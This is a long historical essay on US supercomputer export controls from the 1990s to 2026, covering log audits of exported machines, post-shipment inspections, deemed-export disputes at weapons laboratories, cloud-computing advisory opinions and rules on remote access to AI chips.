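Forecasting is unusually well suited to this kind of checking because a weather service runs the same models over the same areas at the same hours every day, and the runs take about the same time. Someone disguising a weapons calculation as the morning forecast would have had to match its usual run time and still produce the real forecast. Christidis had also tuned these programs himself, and he later published a paper showing that WRF, a widely used weather model, behaved almost identically on different IBM systems.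 With that knowledge, he could estimate how long a WRF job should take and notice one that ran far too long.

Research is much less regular. *Supporting meteorological service*, a 2018 presentation by Wei and Zhao of CMA's computing staff, shows that half of the last IBM computer in Beijing was set aside for research. Scientists rewrite their programs, try finer grids and abandon runs that fail, so odd-looking jobs are common. The processors were busy 70% to 80% of the time on average, with peaks of 95%. A hidden program that took 1% of the capacity for three months would have used the equivalent of the whole computer for about 22 hours, and nobody would have noticed it in the totals. Christidis could have found it only by checking individual users and programs. He did sort the logs that way, but it is not known how finely.

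Christidis was also watching a single customer, but its machines were at several sites. Wei and Zhao list IBM machines in Beijing and seven other cities, from Shanghai to Urumqi, with about two-fifths of the combined peak speed outside the capital. Christidis said he had "all the logs from everywhere" and "all the keys", which would have made it hard for CMA to withhold a file. But a person with full administrative rights over a computer can usually delete an entry before anyone collects the log. If Chinese administrators had those rights, some jobs might have been missing from the logs even if he had every file.

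His employer, IBM, wanted to sell CMA its next computer, and an accusation of weapons work would probably have ended the relationship. But IBM also had good reason to fear a scandal. In 1998 one of its subsidiaries pleaded guilty to 17 export violations over computers for a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and paid an $8.5 million fine.

An employee in that position had reason both to look hard for misuse and to welcome an innocent explanation. Nothing in his account suggests that anyone independent repeated his sorting.

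A clean record is more reassuring the more likely the reviewer was to catch misuse. If Christidis would have noticed a disguised weapons program half the time, his finding nothing halves the odds that there was one. If he would have noticed it only one time in ten, the odds fall by just a tenth. More quarters of clean logs add little if the same disguise works every time. Someone could have measured his success rate by planting disguised test programs among the real jobs, but there is no sign that anyone did.

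Some militarily useful work would have passed even a perfect review, as with the Soviet scientists' nuclear-war climate models in 1985. A model that simulates how smoke or dust moves through the air can also simulate the spread of a chemical agent.

Still, the clean record on nuclear weapons is probably accurate. The Next Platform's writer found it unsurprising, since a government that wanted a computer for secret work would not choose an American one. Even in the 1990s, Chinese weapons designers had other computers that were less closely watched. In the first nine months of 1998, American exporters gave notice of plans to send 434 high performance computers to China without a licence. By the time of the interview, China also had the world's fastest computer, Tianhe-2. Christidis's presence may have helped to keep weapons work off CMA's machines, but nobody can separate that effect from the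 effect of having other computers available.

In 2018 CMA moved most of its work to a computer from the Chinese manufacturer Sugon. The new machine's peak speed was about eight times that of the IBM system in Beijing. Its main processors came from Intel, so CMA still depended on an American supplier for parts, but it no longer needed an American company to install and tune the whole machine.

### Four devices from 1994

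Engineers in the United States had been working on tools that would have strengthened a review like this one. Congressional investigators who studied China's purchases of American technology described four such tools that were in advanced development in 1994. The developers expected to begin testing within two years.

One was a version of the UNIX operating system that would run only approved programs. It was meant for places such as weather centres, banks, oil companies and car makers, which use a limited set of software. If the system recognised programs by their contents, renaming a file would not get an unapproved program past it. But even a weather service changes its software often. Wei and Zhao count more than 17,000 code updates at CMA since 2010, and over 500 version releases and bug fixes, which is more than one a week. Somebody would have had to understand every new version well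 enough to judge whether to approve it.

Another was a "black box", a sealed recorder like an aircraft's. It might have used write-once optical discs so that an administrator could not erase an entry. This would have resolved the doubt about whether Christidis's logs were complete, but it would not have made them easier to interpret.

A harsher idea was "meltdown" software, which would stop the computer from running unless the manufacturer updated the operating system at fixed times. The seller would then keep some power over the machine for as long as the buyer used it. A weather service would have had an obvious reason to refuse, since a dispute between governments could have left it without forecasts during typhoon season.

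The last group of tools would use fixed rules or pattern recognition to search the logs automatically and pick out the few jobs that deserved a closer look, a task Christidis did by hand.

Officials were pessimistic about seeing any of this in wide use soon. Nobody had shown that the devices were cheap, that they would detect most misuse, or that a determined adversary could not bypass them. Bypassing was a serious concern for exported computers, because the owner has years alone with the hardware and can try to remove a recorder or install another operating system. Proposals to put electronic tags on exported equipment had also run into the problem that customers would buy untagged products unless every seller took part. Computers designed to stop working would presumably have had the same problem.

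### What became of the devices

Automated log analysis had the best prospects in 1994, and Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, did put it into use. The laboratory already had a system called NADIR that monitored its network for misuse. *An automated computer misuse detection system for UNICOS (1994)* describes an extension to the laboratory's Cray supercomputers, which ran an operating system called UNICOS. The software summarised each user's activity in a statistical profile, compared the profile with rules written by experts, and reported suspicious behaviour to security auditors. By the following year, according to *A progress report on UNICOS misuse detection at Los Alamos*, it was also comparing users with their own past behaviour in near real time.

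Los Alamos was protecting its computers from its own users, but the owner of an exported computer might itself want to hide how the computer was used.

There is little evidence that exported computers carried any of the four devices. The government's 1996 list of safeguard conditions drew on some of the same ideas in its certified programs and statistical profiles of jobs, but the standard plan dropped both. When the Bureau of Export Administration described its safeguards to Congress in late 1997, it mentioned licences, published lists of dangerous buyers, record-keeping and visits, but none of the four devices. About a year later, congressional investigators still classed the devices as potential methods. Some exported computers may have carried one, but the devices clearly had not become routine.

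Los Alamos later improved on the idea of approving programs in advance. Route Fifty (2020) reported on a system there that compares each running program's control flow graph, a map of the paths the program can take through its instructions, with a catalogue of graphs for permitted programs. Giving a program a false file name does not change its graph. The laboratory had in mind people who hijack supercomputers to mine cryptocurrency, as intruders with stolen credentials had done at academic centres across Europe in May 2020. Mining programs and weather models have different instructions, so their graphs should differ. A forbidden input to a permitted program is harder to detect, because the program's graph stays the same.

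The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another Energy Department laboratory, tried machine learning. Its software learns the patterns of legitimate scientific programs and flags anything strange for a human operator (PNNL, 2020). The researchers had to train it mainly on legitimate programs because no large collection of real misuse existed. Christidis had faced the same problem in Beijing, where he knew very well what a weather program looked like in a log but had never seen a disguised weapons program in one.

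## What the US government checked after computers were shipped, 1996–2004

Christidis read the weather service's logs for IBM. In September 1998, GAO reported that Commerce Department officials said they might have reviewed such logs of exported computers for the government in the past, but no longer did. The officials also said they had made no short-notice visits, did no remote monitoring, and regarded monitoring the safeguard plans as ultimately the exporter's responsibility.

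The government had written all these powers into licence conditions but was not using them, though there were few computers to check. From January 1996 to September 1997, American companies sent 220 high performance computers to Tier 3 countries, 185 of them to China, Israel, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia. By GAO's count, only 20 of the 185 had an individual licence, and 18 of those were in Israel. Even counting the machines of buyers who had made promises under older licences, a small team could probably have read the logs of the few dozen computers involved.

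A lack of skill is a more likely explanation. GAO found that the officials who visited exported computers had received no training specific to computers. Energy Department laboratories had the necessary experts, but Commerce was in charge of the visits.

Even perfect enforcement of safeguard plans would have covered only about one in nine of these computers. The other 165 shipped without individual licences, so they normally had no safeguard plans to enforce.

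Exporters also had to know where their computers were to do this work, and some did not. They were required to keep records of who received each computer above 2,000 MTOPS, but GAO found companies that had listed resellers as the final users. One company recorded the purpose of several overseas sales as "resale". Another required its resellers by contract to identify the final users, so better records were possible.

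### What a visit could establish

The government's main check after delivery was the post-shipment verification, a visit to confirm that equipment was where it should be. These visits were rare: American embassy staff made 20 to check digital computers over three calendar years, and teams from Washington made another 19 to check high performance computers in 1997.

A team usually consisted of two agents, who spent two or three weeks in one or more countries. They also checked prospective buyers and explained American export rules to local businesses. According to GAO's 1999 account, Commerce told them to record the computer's serial number and, if possible, find out whether the owner had upgraded it. They had to ask whether anyone had remote access and, if so, who and why. They also looked for signs of military ownership or weapons work, and for security that seemed too strict for a commercial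 site.

A serial number is good evidence of where a computer is, but not of how it is used, and officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that owners could easily conceal the use. Experts could have examined the data inside the machine, but GAO described this as costly and intrusive. Agents who asked about remote access also had to rely on the owner's answer unless they examined the accounts.

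Commerce called a visit "favorable" if the agents saw the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the licence or the exception that had allowed the sale. The agents could confirm that the computer had not been stolen or resold by that day, but they could not rule out that someone had used it to run a forbidden program.

Some governments did not let American officials make the visits. Britain, France and Germany did the checks themselves and sent Washington the results. China refused all checks until June 1998.

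### Arzamas-16 and Changsha

The two best-documented failures of the period happened before anyone could have monitored the computers' use. One involved Arzamas-16, the Russian laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the United States had refused several times to approve computer exports to Russia for nuclear work. Russia then evaded the licence requirement and obtained 16 IBM computers for the laboratory (17 according to GAO).

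An IBM subsidiary, IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd., pleaded guilty over this sale in July 1998. Its $8.5 million fine was the maximum, $500,000 for each of the 17 counts.

The United States first insisted that Russia return the computers. After two years of negotiations, Russia instead agreed to move them out of the laboratory to a new commercial computing centre, which opened in October 1999. The centre was in Sarov, the same town as the laboratory, so the computers stayed close to the weapons designers.

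The other case began in Hong Kong. In December 1996 Automated Systems, a reseller for the American company Sun Microsystems, sold a Sun server to a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that specialised in parallel computing. The server changed hands again before delivery, and in March 1997 it went directly to an institute in Changsha, in Hunan province. The Department of Commerce put its speed at about 2,700 MTOPS. Computers of that speed needed a licence for military buyers in China but not for civilian ones, so the control depended entirely on knowing who the buyer was.

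In June 1997 Automated Systems told Sun it had understood that the institute was a college under the education ministry and would use the server for teaching, research and some outside projects. Frank Deliberti, a senior export enforcement official at Commerce, asked the US embassy in Beijing about the institute and passed the answer to Sun. Sun then began trying to recover the server.

China's trade ministry at first told the embassy that the institute had no connection with the military. It later said that the institute did not exist, that the end-use statements Sun had received through its reseller were fictitious, and that the real buyer was the Yuanwang Corporation, which reportedly belonged to the state commission for defence science and industry. The ministry also claimed that Sun had known about Yuanwang's military ties. It treated the affair as a misunderstanding between private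 parties and would not help to get the server back. The server returned to the United States on 6 November 1997.

American officials evidently believed that the institute was real. They charged Sun with exporting the server to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a military centre for missile and rocket research, according to the trade publication FreightWaves. They also barred two Sun subsidiaries from doing business with the institute for a year. The penalties came in December 2003, more than six years after the server had been returned. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports* (2003), Sun and the subsidiaries paid $291,000 to settle this and other charges, and Automated Systems paid $22,000. Sun told the Los Angeles Times that it neither admitted nor denied the allegations (*Sun Microsystems Fined $291,000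 in Crackdown*).

In both the Arzamas-16 and Changsha sales, the sellers failed to screen the buyer or ignored what they knew. They shipped the computers without licences, so there was no safeguard plan for either buyer to break. A government review of the buyer before shipment might have prevented either sale, but reading logs would not have.

### Did anyone break a safeguard plan?

The government fined companies for breaking the terms of computer licences, but the known cases concern shipments and paperwork. The Bureau of Export Administration fined Gold Valley Technology, a Hong Kong company, and U-Freight, a Californian shipping agent, $20,000 each for arranging shipments to China in September 1993 that broke a licence condition, and suspended half of each fine. In 1999, the Department of Commerce also imposed a $30,000 penalty on a Sun company in Hong Kong over shipments made in September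 1993, even though the government had stopped controlling such computers in December 1993.

The 2003 settlement with Sun covered breaches of conditions on eight licences, which FreightWaves describes as failures to file shipping documents. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Charging Letter* also accused Sun of losing track of its paperwork for a high performance computer it had sent to China in 1998. The bureau's *Settlement Agreement* with Sun alleges that Sun, as the exporter, did not comply with a condition of another licence, from June 2002, for a computer that went to Syria.

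None of these cases involved an accusation that the user ran a forbidden program or let in an unauthorised remote user. This is weak evidence that users kept their promises, because somebody had to compare the logs with the approved uses to find such a breach, and Commerce had stopped doing so.

Some sellers did monitor how their computers were used, as IBM did in Beijing, and the clean reports from there are some evidence that users followed the rules. But it is unclear how many safeguard plans were in force in these years, how many sellers monitored compliance with them, and what happened if a seller found something odd. Without that information, nobody can estimate how often users broke the rules.

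### The 1998 notification law

The sales to Russian weapons laboratories and a Chinese military buyer led Congress to require advance notice of computer exports to Tier 3 countries, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reviewed the notices, and if any of them objected in writing, the exporter needed a licence.

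Companies began sending notices on 3 February 1998. By 19 March 1999 the agencies had reviewed 938 proposed exports and let 828 go ahead without a licence. They objected to 101, and Commerce sent the other nine back as incomplete. Of the 101 licence applications that followed, Commerce approved 16, denied six and returned 79 without a decision. GAO considered these 79 exports blocked too, because the companies could not ship without a licence.

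Some of those companies may have tried again later. Commerce had no system for tracking resubmitted applications and relied on staff to remember them or exporters to mention them, though one licensing officer said there had been very few. In some cases the exporter withdrew the application and sold the customer a computer below 2,000 MTOPS instead. The 16 approved buyers had to follow a safeguard plan, so the review also led to supervision of some computers that would otherwise have shipped without any.

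The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Defense Department made most of the objections (59 and 55, respectively). Commerce made three and Energy none, though Commerce said that agencies often did not object once another had done so. Nine of the proposed buyers already had an American high performance computer that had been exported without a licence. Commerce pointed out that these nine cases were under 3% of such earlier exports. GAO replied that they still showed the new process could identify suspect buyers.

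The law also required Commerce to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to a Tier 3 country after 18 November 1997, with or without a licence, but set no deadline for the visits. The table shows GAO's figures for the first year.

| Country | Computers exported | Computers visited | Share visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
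| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Other Tier 3 countries | 35 | 9 | 26% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

Commerce rated all 104 completed visits favourable. In another, unfinished visit, it found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. These may be the two servers that Sun shipped to the Egyptian Army in December 1997, one of the matters in the 2003 settlement. The number, date and type of buyer fit, and GAO's list of unfinished visits includes two Egyptian computers in the category that covered machines under investigation. If they are the same, Commerce did detect a diversion through a visit, but it was the kind that visits are good at detecting, in which a computer had reached the wrong user, and the penalty took years.

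William Reinsch, the under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, thought visiting every computer was a waste of money. In the Bureau of Export Administration's *Commerce Report* (1999), he complained that his staff spent too much time disturbing banks, insurers and telephone companies, and asked Congress to let them choose whom to visit. More than half of the computers they had visited were in utilities, communications and finance.

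He had a point about repeat visits, because the law required one for each computer even if agents had already been to the same customer. But the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency saw a risk in some telephone companies. Of its 59 objections, 29 concerned telecommunications buyers in China, which its officials believed had close ties with the military and could use the computers for command and control. Commerce also told GAO that the visits took agents away from investigations and other enforcement work, but it could not name a case in which it had skipped another visit for that reason.

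### China's terms for visits

China accounted for almost half of the computers exported in the first year and two-thirds of those that nobody had visited. The US and Chinese governments had been arguing about visits since the early 1980s. They reached an arrangement only in June 1998, around the time of President Clinton's summit in Beijing, and it was not legally binding.

A House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox, which was investigating transfers of American technology to China, judged the terms wholly inadequate. According to the committee, China regarded an American request for a visit as non-binding and could decide whether and when to allow one. A Chinese ministry would carry out the check, and US embassy staff could attend only if China invited them. China would allow no check on a computer that had been in the country for more than six months.

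These terms would have defeated most attempts to enforce a safeguard plan. A buyer could prepare for the visit, or wait six months and then use the computer as it liked. The standard plan let American inspectors arrive on short notice, but they could not use that right if the Chinese government refused them entry. The Clinton administration told the committee that China would object if the terms were published, so the committee could not describe them more fully.

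Commerce presented the visits more favourably. One of its officials told the committee that the Chinese ministry carried out the checks with the American commercial attaché present. The Bureau of Export Administration's *U.S. Completes 100th End-Use Check in China* (2000) describes an American representative visiting the users to confirm that they were following their licences. The two descriptions may differ because practice improved after the first year, or because Commerce wanted to present the arrangement as a success. Either way, the Americans still needed China's cooperation to visit the users.

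The arrangement also left out most of the computers already in China. Of the 190 that nobody visited in the first year, 105 had arrived before the arrangement took effect, and China would not allow visits to them. Another 82 arrived later without an end-user certificate from the Chinese trade ministry, which China required before it would consider a visit. US rules had not required exporters to obtain one. Commerce corrected this in January 1999 by requiring a certificate for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS shipped after 11 February.

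The number of visits then rose. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Increase in Computer Exports and Verifications* (1999) reported 46 visits in China in the second year and more than 240 across Tier 3. Exports had also grown, to nearly 700 computers, 473 of which went to China. Agents had no problems on any of the visits in China.

This was less reassuring than it sounded because, as Reinsch himself explained, Commerce had to ask for every computer and could not get to them all, so the country receiving them could "pick and choose" which ones it showed. A government with something to hide would show inspectors a computer at a civilian site such as a bank. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that Michael Garcia, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, testified in January 2002 that the backlog of inspections had reached about 700. Some of those computers were no longer powerful enough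 to be controlled. But Garcia also said that Chinese authorities had denied access to advanced computers with potential military uses, so the inspections were missing some of the most important machines.

By then Congress had made fewer visits compulsory. From October 1999, whenever the President raised the performance level for advance notices, the level for compulsory visits rose with it. By October 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security required exporters to report on licensed shipments to Tier 3 countries only for computers above 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the original level for compulsory visits.

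### Licence conditions that agents did not check

In January 2004 GAO published a broader study of post-shipment visits, covering all dual-use goods in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. Commerce had approved 7,680 licences for 14 countries of concern, including China, India, Israel and Russia. It had attached conditions to 99% of them. Agents and embassy staff had completed visits for 428 licences, or about 6%, and rated 82% of these visits favourable.

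GAO's reviewers read the trip reports and found that some favourable ratings were based on little evidence. In 62 cases, more than one in six of the favourable results, the agents had approved an item that none of them had seen. In 104 cases they had visited the importer instead of the company using the goods, and they rated 57 of those visits favourable. Commerce later accepted that the specific examples GAO had criticised should not have been rated favourable.

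The reviewers also spoke to 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia that agents had visited. Nine said the agents had not asked about the licence conditions or tried to check them. Only five of the 25 companies had a copy of the conditions, and another 13 knew of them but had nothing in writing. When the reviewers asked one Indian company for its licence conditions, it gave them the sales contract, which set out the terms of payment.

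Buyers of powerful computers should have been better informed, since they signed their safeguard plans themselves. But Commerce also used 54 standard conditions, one of which barred a buyer from connecting equipment to a wide-area network without American permission. A computer centre that had never seen this condition could have given remote users access without realising it was breaking the licence.

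GAO also surveyed the agents, and 26 of 35 replied. About two-thirds said it was easy to assess whether the user of a digital computer was following the licence conditions. This is surprising, because the Energy Department's experts had said users could easily hide what a computer was doing. The agents may have had simpler conditions in mind, such as the computer's location. About three-quarters of the agents rated information systems, including software, as average or difficult to assess. More than three-quarters had received no training in electronics, telecommunications or information security.

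In February 2003, Commerce made a much more thorough check of whether a Chinese company was using semiconductor manufacturing tools as its licence required. A team of engineers from Commerce and the Defense Department spent a day learning about the equipment and how to test for compliance. They then examined the tools in China and concluded that the company had followed the conditions. A similar team could have examined a supercomputer's logs and programs, but only with the owner's cooperation.

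Unfavourable visits had limited consequences. Commerce put 53 companies on an internal watch list after 81 unfavourable visits worldwide. Other exporters could not see the list, and a company on it could still receive a licence. Commerce officials said that none of their closed enforcement cases had begun with a visit.

Commerce replied that GAO expected too much of the visits. It said a visit confirmed an item's location and use "at one point in time" and could not guarantee compliance for the life of a licence. It added that visits also helped officials decide on later applications, and cited a recent refusal that had followed a bad visit. GAO answered that Commerce itself, in guidance from June 2000, had called the visits the first line of defence against illegal transfers after export.

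Commerce was right that visits had limits, but for computers this was a reason to read the logs, which could cover the months when no inspector was there. Commerce instead said that it had introduced new training for agents before each trip, which two agents had received by December 2003, and that it would start requiring exporters to give buyers the conditions in writing.

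## Whether remote use counts as an export: weapons laboratories and cloud services, 1998–2014

Safeguard plans and inspections applied to computers that had left the United States. When a foreigner ran programs on a computer that stayed in the country, officials first had to decide whether that counted as an export. The 1985 dispute over university supercomputers had not settled this question, and it came up again in 1998 at the nuclear weapons laboratories, which had the most powerful computers in the world.

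### The Cox committee and the weapons laboratories

The Cox committee examined foreigners' access to the laboratories' computers as well as China's terms for visits. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee's five Republicans and four Democrats unanimously adopted a classified report on 30 December 1998, and the public version came out on 25 May 1999. In the chapter *High Performance Computers*, the committee argued that a foreign national who used a laboratory's high-performance computer, in person or over the internet, was generally receiving a deemed export. This is a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which the regulations treat as an export to that person's country.

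If the committee was right, the laboratories had been ignoring the law. Commerce Department officials could not remember any weapons laboratory applying for a deemed export licence. The committee wanted Chinese visitors to have no more computing power than the United States would sell to China. But the laboratories did not rate their computers in MTOPS, and many had trouble converting from their own units. The committee found foreign nationals using one computer that was modest by the Energy Department's standards but well above the control threshold.

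The committee also complained that nobody effectively audited the programs Chinese users ran, so the laboratories could not rule out weapons work. The misuse detection software at Los Alamos could flag unusual behaviour, but it could not determine what a program calculated. In its discussion of the laboratories, the committee gave no example of a Chinese visitor running a program for weapons work.

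Five universities were helping the laboratories simulate nuclear tests, which gave hundreds of their students and staff access to the laboratories' computers. Up to half of these people were foreign nationals. The committee warned that some might have ties to foreign intelligence services, though it offered no evidence that any did.

The committee was also unhappy that Chinese citizens with green cards could use the computers on the same terms as Americans and then return to China. But the laboratories were following the rule. The Department of Commerce confirmed in its guidance that deemed export controls do not apply to permanent residents. For other foreigners, the department looks at their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it treats a Chinese citizen who has become Canadian as a Canadian. The laboratories could therefore have complied fully and still let some of the people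 who worried the committee use the computers without a licence.

### Does running a program release technology?

Suppose a Chinese physicist visits Los Alamos, runs a program she wrote on a supercomputer there, and takes the results home. The computer stays in the United States, and the deemed export rule does not cover hardware. The laboratory has not given her any source code, because the program is her own. The laboratory needs a licence only if it has given her controlled technology, meaning information for the development, production or "use" of a controlled product.

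The regulations define "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. In 2011 GAO explained that Commerce counted information as "use" technology only if it was enough for all six activities. The physicist knows how to submit a job but not how to overhaul the machine, so her knowledge does not meet this test. Commerce officials told GAO that they wanted foreign researchers to be able to operate controlled equipment without learning enough to copy it. The export lawyer Clif Burns applied Commerce's interpretation to supercomputers and concluded that a foreign national who merely operates one does not receive a deemed export (Burns (2011), in *Archive for the 'Deemed Exports' Category*).

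Her visit could still involve a deemed export if the laboratory showed her the source code of its own controlled programs or explained how the computer was built. Even letting her inspect equipment can release technology. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, for example, warns that its supercomputers include proprietary Cray technology that foreign nationals cannot access without a licence. These cases depend on what she learns about the laboratory's machines and software, not on how much computing time she gets, and an audit of her own programs would not reveal such an export.

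The committee's claim about the internet has another problem. If the physicist logs in from Beijing and the laboratory sends her controlled technology, that is an ordinary export to China, not a deemed export. If the laboratory sends her only the results of her own program, it has released no more about the computer than it did when she visited.

In 1998 the committee had some excuse for reading the rule differently. According to GAO, Commerce's inspector general found in 2004 that the department's own senior licensing officials disagreed about what "use" meant. The inspector general also noted that teaching someone to operate a machine often passes on controlled information. The confusion lasted for years. On Commerce's advice, the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, applied for 37 deemed export licences. Commerce spent 17 months processing the applications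 before telling the agency that it did not need to apply, although the definition had not changed.

The committee's security argument, which echoed the Pentagon's in 1985, was stronger than its legal argument. But a rule about technology and source code was the wrong way to limit what foreigners could compute.

Published criticism of the committee concentrated on other matters. In *The Cox Committee Report*, an assessment from Stanford University, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) called the committee's language inflammatory and found factual errors and unsupported accusations. They objected that the committee accused the laboratories of failing to meet "minimal standards" of security without defining those standards. They also noted that American designers had not needed advanced computers for the two warheads whose secrets China had allegedly stolen. That is a fair point about design,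 but the committee also worried about maintaining and modifying warheads without nuclear tests, for which computers matter more. None of the assessment's four essays was about the committee's chapter on computers, so the assessment did not examine the committee's reading of the deemed export rule.

### The Energy Department's response

In November 1998 the Secretary of Energy ordered a task force to review foreign nationals' use of HPCs and report within six months. Its conclusions are unclear. When the Cox report came out the following May, the White House largely accepted its recommendations but rejected some of the proposed legislation. According to Government Executive's *Agencies to respond to report of Chinese spying* (1999), the Energy Department was already leading a review of the laboratories' programmes with China and other sensitive countries.

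That month the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Export Licensing Process for Dual-Use and Munitions Commodities* (1999) described how the laboratories handled export rules. The laboratories generally relied on the employee hosting a foreign visitor to decide whether the visit raised export concerns. At Oak Ridge, 13 of the 17 hosts the inspectors interviewed said this was not their responsibility. Five were hosting people from nuclear institutions abroad, and none of the five had considered applying for a licence. One man said he was a Chinese visitor's host only on paper, because the host had to be an American citizen, and that the real host was also Chinese.

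Those in charge did not understand the rule much better. Oak Ridge's export compliance manager sent every host a letter containing a sentence from the regulations that seemed to exempt federally funded research centres from licensing. When the inspectors asked whether this meant none of the laboratory's scientists needed a licence, he said he was not sure what the sentence meant.

In July 1998 an internal counterintelligence study had suggested that one might expect a number of licence applications, since visitors had relatively free access to areas with high performance computers. But the visits the inspectors described in most detail involved possible exposure to laser technology, not computer use. The laboratories may well have broken the deemed export rule, but that is not evidence for the committee's view that computer use was in itself an export.

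Ten months later, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of the Department of Energy's Export License Process* (2000) reported that the laboratories were training hosts and checking visits from sensitive countries more carefully. Specialists examined 31 proposed visits and assignments and thought that four, all at Oak Ridge, might need a licence. Commerce had still not clarified its guidance. In November 1999, Energy had formally asked Commerce to confirm what Commerce officials had said at a meeting, but it had received no reply by late March. Energy then set up a group to write its own working definition of deemed exports. The inspectors also recommended written guidance on hosts' duties, which the Office of Inspector General found was still missing in April 2004.

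Commerce did little to supervise even the deemed export licences it issued. It attached security conditions to nearly all of them, but GAO found that the department started a programme to monitor those conditions in fiscal 2006 and stopped it after fiscal 2007.

### Why renting out a computer was not an export

In October 2008 a company asked Commerce whether export rules applied to cloud computing, in which customers run programs over the internet on a provider's pool of computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied on 13 January 2009 with an advisory opinion, a formal answer based on the facts the company had described. One of these facts was that the company could not see what programs its customers ran. BIS reasoned as follows:

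1. The EAR cover exports of commodities, software and technology.
2. A provider that rents out computing capacity does not ship or transmit any of these to the customer.
3. The customer therefore receives a service, and this service is not subject to the EAR.
4. Since the service is not subject to the EAR, the provider does not have to ask about the customer's nationality.

The opinion concerned a commercial service, but its reasoning also undermines the Cox committee's claim, because a laboratory that gives a visitor only an account is not transmitting a commodity, software or technology either.

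A provider that sent a customer controlled software for connecting to the service was still exporting it. Manuals, instructions or consulting could also be controlled technology if they were not publicly available. BIS warned that the Treasury Department might separately require a licence to serve countries or people under its sanctions.

A separate part of the EAR restricts what Americans may do for foreign weapons programmes, even when they export nothing. It required a provider to get a licence if the provider knew that its service would directly assist missile work in or by certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. "Knowledge" included being aware that this was highly probable. If the provider knew that a customer would be involved in certain missile activities, it also had to consider the customer's location, though not their nationality. The opinion did not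 discuss nuclear weapons, which had been the main worry at the laboratories.

This duty depended on knowledge that a provider was unlikely to gain if it could not see its customers' programs, and BIS did not tell the company to start inspecting those programs.

BIS also decided that the provider was not the exporter of the results of a customer's calculations, because the user gained most from sending them abroad. But the regulations define an exporter as a person in the United States, so if a foreign customer took results home, the opinion left no exporter. An American customer could be the exporter, and the law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) warned that BIS had put the burden of compliance on users rather than providers.

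The company had also asked about computers exported under the licence exception, which at the time barred nationals of five embargoed countries from using them. BIS said that the ban still applied if a provider could tell which machine each customer was using. It did not apply if the software spread work across many machines and nobody could tell which ones a customer was using, because a ban would then also have affected machines that the exception did not cover. In effect, a provider could avoid the restriction on a computer by connecting it to a large enough pool.

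### Foreign administrators and software in the cloud

The second opinion, from January 2011, concerned a cloud provider's foreign staff. An American manufacturer might store controlled engineering drawings on a cloud service where a foreign network administrator could read them. BIS answered that the provider was not an exporter and so could not make a deemed export to its administrator. In *Once More Unto the Breach* (Export Law Blog, 2011), Burns called this illogical because a person who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology makes a deemed export without being an exporter in the ordinary sense. He also noted that BIS had not addressed whether the manufacturer would be liable.

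BIS's third opinion, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), extended the reasoning from computers to software. It said that foreign governments did not need a licence to use certain restricted encryption programs on an American server. BIS reasoned that the user sends data to the server and receives processed data back, so although there may be an export of technology, "there is no export of software". A government could therefore use all of a program's functions without a licence, even if it would have needed one to obtain a copy. DeButts (2014), a lawyer, wrote that the opinion completed the explanation of how companies could sell cloud services abroad without export authorisation. Users of a hosted AI model also send data to a server and receive processed data back.

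### Why safeguard plans could reach remote users

The government had regulated remote users for years through safeguard plans without having to claim that remote use was an export. The seller needed a licence to ship the computer, and BIS could make control of remote access a condition of that licence. When the computer stayed in the United States, BIS had no licence to attach such a condition to.

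| | Exported computer under the standard safeguard plan | Computer in the United States, rented through a cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| Remote users | Need BIS authorisation | Need no BIS authorisation |
| Nationality | Nationals of six countries need US permission | Provider need not ask under the EAR, but sanctions may apply |
| Purpose | Only activities that BIS has approved | Any, unless the provider knows of certain weapons work |
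| Records | Two years of usage data | No requirement in the opinions |
| US inspection | On short notice | No provision in the opinions |

A Chinese research institute therefore needed BIS's permission to run its own programs on a licensed supercomputer in Saudi Arabia, and someone might have had to sign an addendum accepting responsibility for its users. The institute could rent an equally powerful computer in Virginia without the permission or the addendum, as long as the American company did not know of any forbidden weapons work.

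In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (December 2023), Heim and Egan told BIS that export controls still did not stop Chinese organisations from using restricted AI chips through cloud providers. They argued that rented computing is easier to control than a chip sold abroad, because the provider can measure each customer's use and cut off access at any time. BIS had claimed the most authority over remote users of computers abroad, where a foreign government could turn away BIS inspectors, and very little over remote users of computers in the United States. The remote access rule of November 2026 was an attempt to close this gap.

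## Rented AI chips and the remote access rule of November 2026

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, with a presumption that officials would refuse them. A year later BIS extended the requirement to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they wanted the chips delivered, so a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could no longer buy them. But a Malaysian company could still buy the same chips and rent them out over the internet, to the subsidiary or to its parent in Beijing. BIS's cloud opinions treated such rentals as a service rather than an export.

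Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, became the best-known supplier of such services. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that it provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, some of them in Malaysia. American officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China itself. Diversion was already illegal, but renting out chips in Malaysia was generally legal. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) calls this gap a loophole. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

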